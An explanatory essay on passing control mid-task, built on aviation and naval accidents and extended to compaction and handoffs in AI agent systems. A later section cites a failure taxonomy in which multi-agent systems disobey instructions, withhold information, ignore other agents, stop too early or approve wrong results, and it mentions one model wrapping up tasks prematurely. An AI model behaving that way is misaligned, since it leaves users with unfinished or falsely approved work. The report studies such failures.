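# Handing over control when the incoming party cannot check the situation

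## What passes in a handover, and what the incoming party cannot check

In a handover, one party (the outgoing party) passes control, responsibility and information about a task to another (the incoming party) while the task is under way. Nurses hand over at the end of a shift, ships' officers at the change of the watch, and pilots when one takes the controls from another. Automated cars hand over to drivers, and AI programs hand over to other AI programs. The incoming party has to act on a situation that the outgoing party may have handled for hours, often with no time to check whether the outgoing party's account of it is true.

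### The crash near Nogales

On the night of April 24, 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an unmanned surveillance aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, along the Mexican border. The crew sat on the ground in Sierra Vista, Arizona, at two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control to the camera console. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed the night from interviews and recorded data, and its *Brief of Accident* (2007) times the crucial events to the second.

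Pilots took turns of about two hours. The accident pilot had flown from 19:00 to 21:00 and came back at 03:00. He later described the change-over briefing as normal, with nothing changed about the flight. Shortly afterwards, a screen on his console went blank, then returned with its data frozen. Crews called this fault a lockup, and the station's log listed 16 of them since December. He decided to switch consoles and told the agent he needed the other seat. The agent moved away and left the station.

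Among the controls on each console was a condition lever, and what it did depended on the job the console was doing. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, set out the positions side by side:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris wider |
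| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns the blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the condition lever in the middle, so the pilot had to push the second console's lever forward to match the first before switching. The checklist for a lockup had five items: stability system on, ignition hot, and three levers to match, starting with the condition lever. The pilot told investigators that he had verified the ignition and the stability system. He was in a "hurry" and did not use the checklist or match the levers. The procedure also called for a second person at the controls during the switch. This was the avionics technician's job, but the technician, who was in the room, never took the seat.

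Control moved to the second console at 03:32:57. One second later, the recorder recorded the lever in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on a display.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency that owned the aircraft, explains how an engine can stop without the pilot knowing. The second console's head-up display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need them. A lower display showed the warning, but listed it among several others in no order of urgency. The station used the same warning tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the satellite link had been lost. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too.

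So the crew cut the radio link on purpose. The pilot and the technician each described this as his own idea. An aircraft of this type that loses its link is supposed to climb and fly a preset route until contact returns, but this one had no engine power and could not climb. Running on its battery, it cut power to the satellite link, which the automatic ignition needed, and to the transponder that let air traffic control identify it. All telemetry ended at 03:35:03, 126 seconds after the switch. The pilot's instructor came in from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft had sunk too low to reach by radio. It hit a hillside at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

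Telemetry later showed that the second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who diagnosed the trouble quickly should have been able to restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had done so after a similar mishap in 2004. The board named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on design, management and mode confusion, in which an operator overlooks the state a system is in and the system then does something he did not expect. The pilot's record gives their view some support. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that he had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B.

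### Control, responsibility, information and state

*Control* is the power to act on the task at a given moment. At 03:32:57 it passed from one console to another, with the same man at the controls before and after. Because he was handing the aircraft over to himself, there was no colleague to mishear him or give a second opinion about what the aircraft was doing. He still missed the most important setting when he changed consoles.

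*Responsibility* is the duty to answer for the outcome. It can pass before control does, after it, or not at all. The pilot kept it through the switch and after the crew cut the link, when he had no control. An air traffic controller asked him where the aircraft was and, by the controller's account, he didn't know. Customs and Border Protection had cleared this pilot to fly only with an instructor physically in the station, so the instructor had a duty to supervise a flight that he could not see or control from the hangar.

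*Information* is what the incoming party learns about the task through speech, writing or a display. Someone can have information without control. The technician read on a status screen that the first console had locked up, but he could only tell the pilot, twice, to switch. A person can also take control without getting the information they need. Only the agent had been using the second console's lever, and he left before anyone asked him about it.

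*State* is everything about the task that bears on the next action, including settings, work done, work owed, open problems and prohibitions. It passes whether or not anyone mentions it. The lever was in the middle position at the handover, so it passed in that position. An older altitude setting passed too. The pilot who set up the mission had entered 9,000 feet as the first altitude the aircraft would seek if it lost its link, and nobody increased it when the aircraft entered airspace with a floor of 14,000 feet. Each pilot who took over that night inherited the setting. The controllers expected 15,000 feet, based on earlier lost-link flights. A normal briefing could omit both the lever and the altitude, since neither mattered until something broke.

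### Why state goes unverified

The incoming party acts partly on *unverified state*, meaning state it has accepted from an account or a display without confirming it. Every handover leaves some unverified state, only partly because of carelessness.

Much of a system's state is hidden from the incoming party. The lost-link altitude was stored in a computer, and pilots could see it only if they called it up. The lever was visible, but its meaning depended on which job the console was doing, and that changed at the switch. Unresolved problems are especially hard to see. Before takeoff, a technician had cleared an earlier lockup by swapping the two consoles' processor cards, and everything then seemed to work. The NTSB pointed out that such a swap may move an unresolved fault to the backup. That information would have been useful to a pilot wondering at 03:33 whether the second console had also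 frozen.

The state of a system can also change during a handover. The 03:00 briefing may have been entirely accurate, but the console locked up soon afterwards. A frozen display makes this problem worse, because old values look exactly like current ones. The system gave no fault message for a lockup, so the pilot was reading outdated values until he inferred the lockup from numbers that had stopped changing.

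Only the outgoing party can answer some questions, and that party has often left. The agent had left the building, and the pilot who had entered the figure of 9,000 feet was not in the station. A written record can replace them only for questions its writer foresaw.

What remains could be checked, given time.

### The time budget

The *time budget* of a handover runs from its start to the moment by which the incoming party must act correctly. Both the checks and the action must fit within it, so time spent confirming the state leaves less time to act on it. Skipping a check saves time but makes a wrong action more likely. An incoming party who has time for only some of the checks must also choose the right ones. The Predator pilot did two of the five checks, and the engine depended on one of the other three.

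In his case, the time budget was very different before and after the switch at 03:32:57. Before it, the engine was running and the autopilot was set to hold altitude, airspeed and heading. Matching three levers would presumably have taken a few seconds. Afterwards, the aircraft was losing altitude and shutting down equipment to save its battery, and he would have had to check the same lever while also dealing with an ambiguous alarm and a blank display. He had 126 seconds before the telemetry ended, which seems like plenty if you already know to check the lever.

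The pilot probably had time to set the lever before the switch, since according to the NTSB his first response to the lockup was to telephone the instructor. But the data on his screen was frozen, so he could not confirm that the aircraft was still flying level or know how much time he had. People in that position tend to assume that they have less time than they do. That is the safer guess if the next step is harmless, but the wrong one if it shuts off the fuel.

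### AI agents, which hand over to themselves

Software now hands over control in the same way. An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, the surrounding software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models autonomously using tools in a loop. The full log of messages, actions and results up to a given point is the agent's *trajectory*.

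The model works from a limited amount of text. The limit is called the context window and is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long job exceeds it. Well before the window is full, models start to recall its contents less accurately, though the decline is more gradual in some than in others. Even a window of a million tokens runs out, and the engineer Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, judges that no window currently planned will hold a 24-hour run.

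When a model's context window is nearly full, the usual remedy is *compaction*. The software asks the model to summarise the history, then opens a new window that begins with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool results. The agent then resumes work from the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

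This is a handover even if the same agent seems to be continuing its work. Control passes to a session that has never seen the earlier trajectory, whereas the Predator pilot remembered having sat in the other chair. The summary is the new session's handover note, and responsibility stays with the people who set the agent to work. The state of the files carries over intact, as the lever's position did, whatever the summary leaves out. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

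An incoming agent has some advantages over the pilot. It can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, and the situation rarely gets worse while it does so. But Anthropic's guide acknowledges that looking things up during the work is slower than having them supplied. Each result also takes up room in the new context window, which brings the next compaction closer. Some state exists only in the old trajectory. If a user typed three hours ago that the agent must leave a certain folder alone, nothing in the folder records that instruction. The guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later", and the successor can't notice such a gap from the summary alone.

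Handovers also happen outside compaction. A lead agent may send out sub-agents that each work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Some developers impose full resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, so engineers added resets to the software around it. The paper also notes that such fixes can become outdated as models improve. How often an agent hands over is therefore partly a design decision, which designers keep revising.

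There are roughly four views about what to do. Advocates of a fixed procedure want the same items in the same order at every handover, so that someone in a hurry cannot stop after the second of five. Others care more about shared understanding, because an incoming party who understands the task's purpose and what is likely to go wrong will notice when the outgoing party's account doesn't fit. People who distrust accounts altogether would have the incoming party check the levers, files or patient directly, or would build a lock that blocks the transfer until the settings agree. Others would hand over less often, since every transfer is another chance to lose something.

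## How handovers go wrong

Which of these remedies is worth the trouble depends on how the handover goes wrong, and it can go wrong in at least four ways. Nobody may be using the controls, or two people may be using them at once. An action that is half done when control changes hands may stay that way. Or control may move somewhere else without anyone noticing. Three air accidents and a collision at sea show these failures fairly clearly, though some of these cases involve more than one.

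### No one holds control

In October 2014, a private pilot in Toccoa, Georgia, was flying a small Piper PA-28 with an instructor in the next seat. They were doing a flight review, a check that US pilots take every two years. The pilot landed once without trouble, took off again and came round for a simulated short-field landing, which is practice for a runway much shorter than the real one. On final approach, the aircraft hit a bank of earth just before the runway, damaging its landing gear and right wing.

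During a flight review, an instructor saw that the aircraft was too low and expected the pilot to add power, but did not touch the controls or say anything. This is the NTSB's account, reprinted in General Aviation News' *Flight review ends in crash* (2016). In a statement quoted in *Training Tip*, an article from the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the pilot admitted to also noticing the low approach and not reacting before the aircraft struck the ground. The NTSB blamed the pilot for failing to control the altitude and the instructor for failing to correct it.

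Both people had the information and could have acted on it, but they hadn't settled who would. The instructor presumably wanted to see whether the pilot would fix the approach unaided, since that is much of the point of a review. The pilot's reasons are harder to guess, but AOPA warns that a junior pilot may assume, perhaps without realising it, that the senior one will take over when something goes wrong. If so, each could have taken the other's silence as a sign that things were under control. It would probably have been enough for either of them to say "power".

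Calling this a failed handover is a little odd, because no handover began. Officially, the pilot was flying throughout. But two people who can both take control need to know when control will pass between them, and these two seem to have had different ideas about when that would happen.

### Two hold control

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, found in its *Final Report* (2012) that the trouble began when ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were in the pilots' seats.

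The copilot who was flying now had to control the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet, in turbulence. *Sustained Stall*, Lacagnina's account for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes how the copilot mistakenly pitched the nose steeply upward while levelling the wings. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

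It was not always clear which copilot was flying. The junior copilot had the job, but the senior one also moved the controls at times. A writer for Smithsonian Magazine who read the transcript of the cockpit recording found no sign that the two ever properly understood which of them was flying. Pilots are supposed to prevent this confusion by saying aloud who is flying each time control passes from one to the other.

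On an Airbus, the controls do little to clear up the confusion. Each pilot has a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat, and the two sticks don't move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks and neither presses the button to take priority, the flight computers add the two commands together, and the aircraft responds in a way neither pilot asked for.

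Linking the controls does not entirely solve this. A Boeing 777's two control columns are linked, but Dubois reports in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* that pilots of an Air France 777 made opposing inputs while abandoning a landing in Paris in April 2022 and partly lost control of the aircraft.

The copilot assigned to fly Flight 447 had already pulled the nose up before control was shared, so shared control did not cause the stall. It probably made the stall harder to recognise and escape, because neither man could tell how much of the aircraft's behaviour came from his own inputs. According to Flying magazine's summary of the findings, the BEA also described poor task sharing between the copilots and profound confusion in the cockpit.

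When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was already outside its normal range of flight, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aviation site Code7700 reports that he spent the final moments standing behind the two copilots, and the newspaper Dawn adds that he did not retake control. He was the most senior person there, but he had missed the beginning. To make sense of the instruments, he needed to know that the speed readings had failed and what the copilots had done since. Only the copilots could brief him, and by the BEA's account they had themselves lost "cognitive control of the situation". Taking a seat and a sidestick would have given him control of the aircraft, but not the information he needed to decide what to do.

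### An action in progress is lost

Earlier that year, on February 25, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Schiphol airport near Amsterdam with three pilots in the cockpit. The first officer was flying. He had flown about 4,000 hours in the air force but was still training at the airline, so the captain was also his instructor, and a safety pilot sat behind them to watch.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The left altimeter showed minus eight feet but flagged no fault, so the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed, used the reading. It switched to a mode intended for the last 27 feet before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right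 altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the proper path to the runway by raising the nose further as the speed dropped.

All three pilots were busy with the landing checklist and missed this. At 10:25:47, about 460 feet above the ground, the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the aircraft was about to stall. The speed was 107 knots, when it should have been 144.

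The remedy was to push the thrust levers fully forward and lower the nose. The first officer started to do both, and the flight recorder shows the levers moving within a second. Two seconds after the warning, with the levers about halfway, the captain called "I have" and took over. The Board thought it "highly probable" that this made the first officer stop pushing the levers. The autothrottle, still on and in its landing mode, pulled them back to idle in about one second.

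One of the pilots then switched off the autothrottle. This stopped it from pulling the levers back again, but they were already at idle and stayed there for about seven seconds while the aircraft stalled. Somebody pushed them fully forward at 10:25:56, nine seconds after the warning. The engines took almost four more seconds to reach full thrust. The recording ended at 10:26:02, with the aircraft in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

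Recovering from a stall would have taken 500 to 800 feet of altitude, and the aircraft had 400 to 450. Simulator tests showed that the crew could have kept flying if they had applied full thrust as soon as the stick shaker started. Seconds therefore mattered, and it is reasonable to ask how many were lost to the takeover.

The captain announced the change of control in two clear words, and nobody in the cockpit had reason to doubt who was flying afterwards. But the extra thrust lasted only as long as the first officer held the levers forward, and he let go. The captain may have assumed that the thrust was already increasing, perhaps because he had seen the levers move. The Board could not establish whether he had a hand on them while he lowered the nose. He could have found the problem by looking at the levers or feeling for them, though he had several other urgent things to look at.

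The takeover was only part of the explanation. Before the captain said anything, the first officer was already pushing the thrust levers against an autothrottle that was set to undo his work. Even if the captain had kept quiet and the first officer had reached full thrust, the levers would presumably have come back once he let go. The Board criticised the stall procedure for not making this danger clear enough.

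A better briefing would not have helped much here, because an outgoing party can't describe an unfinished action in the two seconds it takes to interrupt it. The captain could have let the first officer finish, or taken the thrust levers before the column, but he would have had to know which part of the recovery was still in progress.

### No one knows where control went

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. A helmsman was steering the ship and working the throttles of its two propeller shafts from one station. At 05:19, the captain noticed the helmsman struggling to do both and ordered control of the throttles, but not steering, moved to the lee helm, the adjacent station. Nobody had planned or discussed this change beforehand.

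The timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) lets readers follow each control separately. The term "after steering", which appears towards the end, refers to a backup steering station away from the bridge.

| Time | Who had steering | Who had the port throttle | Who had the starboard throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | Helm | Helm | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm | Helm |
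| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Helm |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | After steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:27 | After steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |

On this timeline, the arrangement the captain had ordered, with steering at the helm and both throttles at the lee helm, came about four minutes late and lasted eleven seconds. The accounts are not fully consistent. The Navy calls the last transfer of steering the fifth but lists only four. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine that drew on the NTSB's report, puts the first throttle transfer before the steering transfer instead of after it.

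The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees right to counter the current. When steering moved to the lee helm at 05:20:39, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The lee helmsman didn't know he now had the steering, and the helmsman knew only that he couldn't steer.

At 05:21, he reported a loss of steering. The tanker Alnic MC, which the destroyer was overtaking, was about 580 yards away. The steering machinery was working properly, but the officers responded as if it had failed, switching to the standby steering units and sending sailors to after steering. A red override button would have returned control to the helm, but the helmsman thought it would transfer control to after steering, and nobody pressed it. The officer in charge of the watch told investigators that she had skipped this step of the emergency procedure because she thought the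 system was already in backup manual mode. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official findings, points out that it wasn't. The system had been in that mode from 04:36 until the steering moved, so her belief would have been correct a minute earlier.

Just after 05:22, the captain ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots. The throttles could be "ganged", or coupled to move together. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the watchkeepers had accidentally separated them during the transfer. The lee helmsman reduced only the port throttle, so the starboard shaft kept turning at nearly twice the speed of the port shaft, and the ship swung left faster. Displays showing both speeds were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, but the mismatch lasted more than a minute. At 05:22:45, the second-in-command noticed that the ship was slowing less than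 expected, and the captain ordered 5 knots. By then, the captain was giving manoeuvring orders directly, without having made the announcement that Navy procedure required when he took over this task.

The aft steering station took control at 05:23:01. The helmsman there did not first check the rudder position on his console, which was already set to 33 degrees left. The transfer put that setting into effect, as had happened with the fuel lever on the Predator's second console, and the ship turned further left. Steering went back to the bridge and then aft again. The lee helmsman matched the throttles at 05:23:24, and by 05:23:44 right rudder had almost stopped the turn. Fourteen seconds later, the tanker's bow hit the destroyer's left side and tore a 28-foot hole in it. A sleeping compartment below the waterline probably flooded in less than a minute. Ten sailors died there, and another 48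 needed medical treatment.

The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after control of the steering moved. According to the NTSB, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, a bridge team that understood the situation could have steered clear until about 30 seconds before the impact. The 14 people on watch there had far more time than the Turkish Airlines crew, but spent much of it treating a fault that did not exist. "Loss of steering" accurately described what the helmsman was experiencing at his station, but everyone took it to mean that the ship had lost steering. The Navy found that the senior officers neither questioned the report nor followed it up.

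Backup manual mode allowed a single mistake at the lee helm to do this. Moving the steering between stations normally took two people, because the computer-assisted modes required watchkeepers at both stations to act. But while the helm was in backup manual mode, the system kept an offer of control open at every other steering station, and a watchkeeper at any of them could accept it from a menu without action by the helmsman.

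Investigators could not determine who made the selection. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate on watch both said they were trying to transfer the throttles. But the NTSB found that the steering transfer was probably one-sided and started from the lee helm, according to its findings as reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

The captain liked backup manual because he believed it connected him more directly to the steering, and captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too. The written guidance named a computer-assisted mode as the normal one. A decent argument for having a one-sided transfer available is that the station giving up control may be on fire. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommends a similar compromise, with destroyers of this type running in computer-assisted modes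 except in an emergency.

The Navy's report stresses the captain's poor decisions and watchkeepers who did not know their equipment. The NTSB named the Navy's lack of oversight as the probable cause, and also criticised the touch-screen controls for making the errors more likely. The background facts seem to favour the NTSB, and they make it hard to blame the lee helmsman for botching the handover. The Navy had barely taught him how to do it. He was on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. The ship's qualification for his job did not require him to show that he could transfer control between stations, and its written procedures did not explain how to shift steering from one bridge station to another.

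### Failures in teams of AI agents

Developers often divide a large job among several AI agents, for example by having one plan a program, another write it and a third test it. The agents in these multi-agent systems constantly hand over work to each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a widely used taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems built on large language models (LLMs).

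Cemri and colleagues started from agents' trajectories, which they call traces, and built their categories from the failures they found. In an early version, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks. The later work covers seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the number of traces behind the taxonomy at more than 200, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger dataset of over 1,600 annotated traces. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories:

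| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | An agent disobeys the task or its assigned role, repeats a step, or loses the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask about something unclear, withholds information, or ignores another agent |
| Task verification | 21.30% | An agent stops too early, or approves a wrong result |

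The shares add up to 100%, so they describe how failures divide up, not the chance that a given run will fail. They are also getting old. The early version was circulating by April 2025, so its traces came from models that are now at least a year and a half old, which is several generations in this field.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same taxonomy to agents built to carry out investigations, and puts inter-agent misalignment at 32.3%. That category includes withholding information (0.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), and restarting the conversation (2.2%). Disobeying explicit task instructions, a specification issue, accounts for 11.8%. These figures don't show that agents rarely fail to pass information on, because they come from one kind of task and an annotator can spot a disobeyed instruction much more easily than a fact that an agent had but never mentioned.

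The Turkish Airlines accident fits the taxonomy best of the four. *LumiMAS* (2025) defines a conversation reset as a restart of the dialogue with loss of context, and the captain's takeover was similar. He started from the controls as he found them, and the half-finished push on the levers was lost. Compaction can cause the same loss in a single AI agent if the summary omits that an operation was only partly complete. The Piper accident resembles withholding information, since both people knew about the problem and neither mentioned it.

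Air France 447 and the McCain are harder to place in MAST. An agent that acts outside its assigned role is a bit like a copilot who moves the controls when it isn't his turn. But the taxonomy has no real equivalent for confusion over who has control, probably because of how the systems it covers are built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures among agents that keep their information private, points out that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, a component that coordinates the agents. If the orchestrator decides whose turn it is, there is always a record of who has control. Agents that work on shared data at the same time lose this protection. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists problems from such deployments, including write conflicts, where two agents change the same record, and stale reads, where an agent acts on an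 outdated copy, as the officer who skipped the override button in effect did.

The comparison with Turkish Airlines also has limits. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps can happen only in a shared process, not when each agent holds its own context. That seems right for failures between agents, although each agent could still lose track of its own earlier work when it compacts its context. The same taxonomy also covers agents that act for different people, where one act can serve one person loyally and fail another. For example, an agent that keeps its client's maximum price to itself is right to withhold that information. Nobody on the McCain's bridge had a client to protect, so the accidents offer little help with this kind of handover.

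The percentages also can't serve as rates of handover failure. An agent working alone can disobey its instructions or drift away from the task, even though drifting counts as inter-agent misalignment. Loss of conversation history, which can spoil a handover, counts as a specification issue.

Time is the largest difference. Cemri and colleagues classified what agents did wrong, but none of their categories covers correct actions taken too late. The Turkish Airlines crew selected full thrust, and the McCain's crew matched the throttles and applied right rudder, but both acted too late. Someone reviewing a log without timestamps might count those as successful corrections.

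Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because capable individuals can still fail badly in a poorly designed organisation. The McCain, with its missing procedures and borrowed sailors, is a fair example. But in the early version of their study, Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve the organisation by defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they were coordinated, and this was not enough either.

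## The case for one fixed procedure

Much of the confusion aboard the McCain came from people not knowing who was steering. Advocates of a fixed procedure want every handover to follow the same steps in the same words, so that nobody has to work out who has control from how the ship or aircraft behaves. They want the procedure followed even when it seems unnecessary, because people in an emergency fall back on habit.

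### Three calls and a look

By 1995, misunderstandings about who was flying, particularly between students and instructors, had contributed to numerous accidents. That year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a procedure for pilots to exchange control in Advisory Circular 61-115, *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program*. Its aim is that "there should never be any doubt as to who is flying the aircraft."

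An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers at once, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then says again, "You have the flight controls." During the exchange, the FAA also recommends a visual check that the other person really has them. The three calls amount to an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, and each does a different job:

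| Step | What it establishes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The incoming pilot knows that the other wants to hand over | The incoming pilot grabs the controls unannounced, and the two push against each other |
| Acceptance | The outgoing pilot knows that someone is ready to take over | The outgoing pilot lets go, and nobody is flying |
| Confirmation | The incoming pilot knows that the other heard the acceptance | The incoming pilot can't tell whether the other has let go |
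| Visual check | The words match what the hands are doing | Someone repeats the words out of habit without taking hold |

A student handing back the controls must also keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." If a call goes unheard, two people are then briefly on the controls, which is usually better than none. But this can still be dangerous, as it was on Air France 447, so the confirmation is worth the extra second.

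The rule depends on a pilot keeping control by holding on to the controls. On the McCain, the software moved the steering to another station even though the helmsman never let go of the wheel. A spoken procedure might have helped if it had required the helmsman and the lee helmsman to name the control they were passing and then check that it had moved. But the lee helmsman thought he was taking a throttle, so he would have had no reason to say "steering".

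The Predator pilot also had a fixed procedure, and skipped most of it. Advocates reasonably answer that the three calls take a few seconds, and that the FAA wants students to learn them at the start of training so that the habit lasts throughout their flying careers. Pilots can practise the calls on any flight with two people at the controls, whereas the Predator crews needed the lockup checklist only when a console failed. The calls also need two people, so each can notice when the other leaves something out, but the Predator pilot was alone at the controls.

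### Why three calls are enough

The instructor who gives the confirmation does not know whether the student heard it. If the student acknowledges it, the student does not know whether the instructor heard the acknowledgement. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that adding more messages never removes this uncertainty.

In one puzzle, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure of the other. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him on the way. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. It arrives, but A doesn't know that, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and without it A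 won't attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived, and every further message has the same problem. Neither general can safely attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages. Whoever sends the last one has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan, the generals must attack together or not at all, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. That message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and the one before that, until no messages are left and B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

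Halpern and Moses explain the trouble in terms of what a group knows. Write E*p* for "everyone in the group knows *p*", E²*p* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*", and so on. A fact is *common knowledge*, written C*p*, when every one of these statements is true:

C*p* = E*p* and E²*p* and E³*p* and so on, without end.

Any plan that guarantees a joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, which has infinitely many levels (each general knows of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on). Each message that arrives adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough. More generally, if messages can get lost, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. A guarantee is still impossible if the second general only has to attack eventually.

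Reliable messages don't entirely solve the problem either. Suppose every message arrives, but may take either no time or ε seconds, and carries no record of when it left. The sender must wait ε seconds after sending a message to be sure that it has arrived. The receiver must wait ε seconds after getting it to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. Each further round of "I know that you know" takes another ε seconds. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people listening to the same announcement never get common knowledge of it, because nobody can be certain exactly when each listener took it in.

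People hand over aircraft every day, though, so the requirement must be stricter than the job needs. After the offer, the student knows that the instructor wants to hand over. After the acceptance, the instructor knows that the student heard the offer. After the confirmation, the student knows that the instructor heard the acceptance. With a fourth message, the instructor would also know that the student heard the confirmation, but none of the instructor's remaining decisions depend on that. A student who misses the confirmation is already flying and can ask.

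The generals need to act at the same moment, but pilots can overlap for a second or two. Halpern and Moses define a weaker condition for cases like this, ε-common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know a fact within ε seconds of one another. It is enough for actions that only have to happen within ε seconds of each other. Two people sitting side by side come close to this, since they usually hear the same words at almost the same time. They can repeat a lost call in seconds, whereas each trip by the messenger takes an hour. They can also make a visual check of the other pilot's hands, which works even if the intercom has failed.

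This theory also supports using identical words. The calls work only if both pilots know what the words mean and each knows that the other does. The pilots can't establish this by exchanging messages in flight without starting the same regress. Halpern and Moses, drawing on Clark and Marshall, describe how people can also get common knowledge by belonging to a community that already has it. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means and know that other drivers know it too.

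The U.S. Navy's *T-34C Contact*, a training manual for one of its aircraft, tells students that they will fly with people of many backgrounds and levels of experience, so "all pilots transfer the controls the same way, regardless of platform". The exchange must use the word "controls". The manual forbids "it", "aircraft" and "command" as substitutes, presumably because they are too easy to misunderstand. "I've got it" could mean that a pilot has spotted another aircraft, and "command" could mean being in charge of the flight.

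### One holder by design

Developers of AI agents can avoid the calls altogether. A company's customer service system might use one agent to sort requests and others to handle refunds or sales. *Handoffs* documents a toolkit from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In that toolkit, a transfer is one more tool the model can use, with a name such as transfer_to_refund_agent.

According to the documentation for LangChain, software for building agents, a tool that hands over control changes a stored variable, such as one named active_agent. The surrounding software reads this variable and sends the conversation to the agent named in it. Because the variable contains one name at a time, exactly one agent is always in charge of the conversation.

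Halpern and Moses had already explained why this works. If several processors share a memory, and everything they know comes from it, then whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all, and they don't need to acknowledge anything. A variable that all the agents' software reads is a shared memory of this kind.

The guarantee covers only the agents that take part in the sharing. Docker's *Handoff Tool* documents a similar feature, which limits transfers to agents that the developer has declared in the same configuration file. Agents on separate machines have to rely on messages again, so engineers use other mechanisms, such as leases and fencing tokens, to stop an agent from acting on control it has already lost.

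The variable also covers less than a pilot means by "the controls", since it only determines which agent takes the next turn in the conversation. If the previous agent started a long job that is still running, changing the variable won't stop the job or alert the new agent to it. LangChain's sample code for transfers between separate agents assumes that the outgoing agent called only the transfer tool at that step. This avoids some of the trouble the Turkish Airlines captain had, but only if developers make sure the assumption holds.

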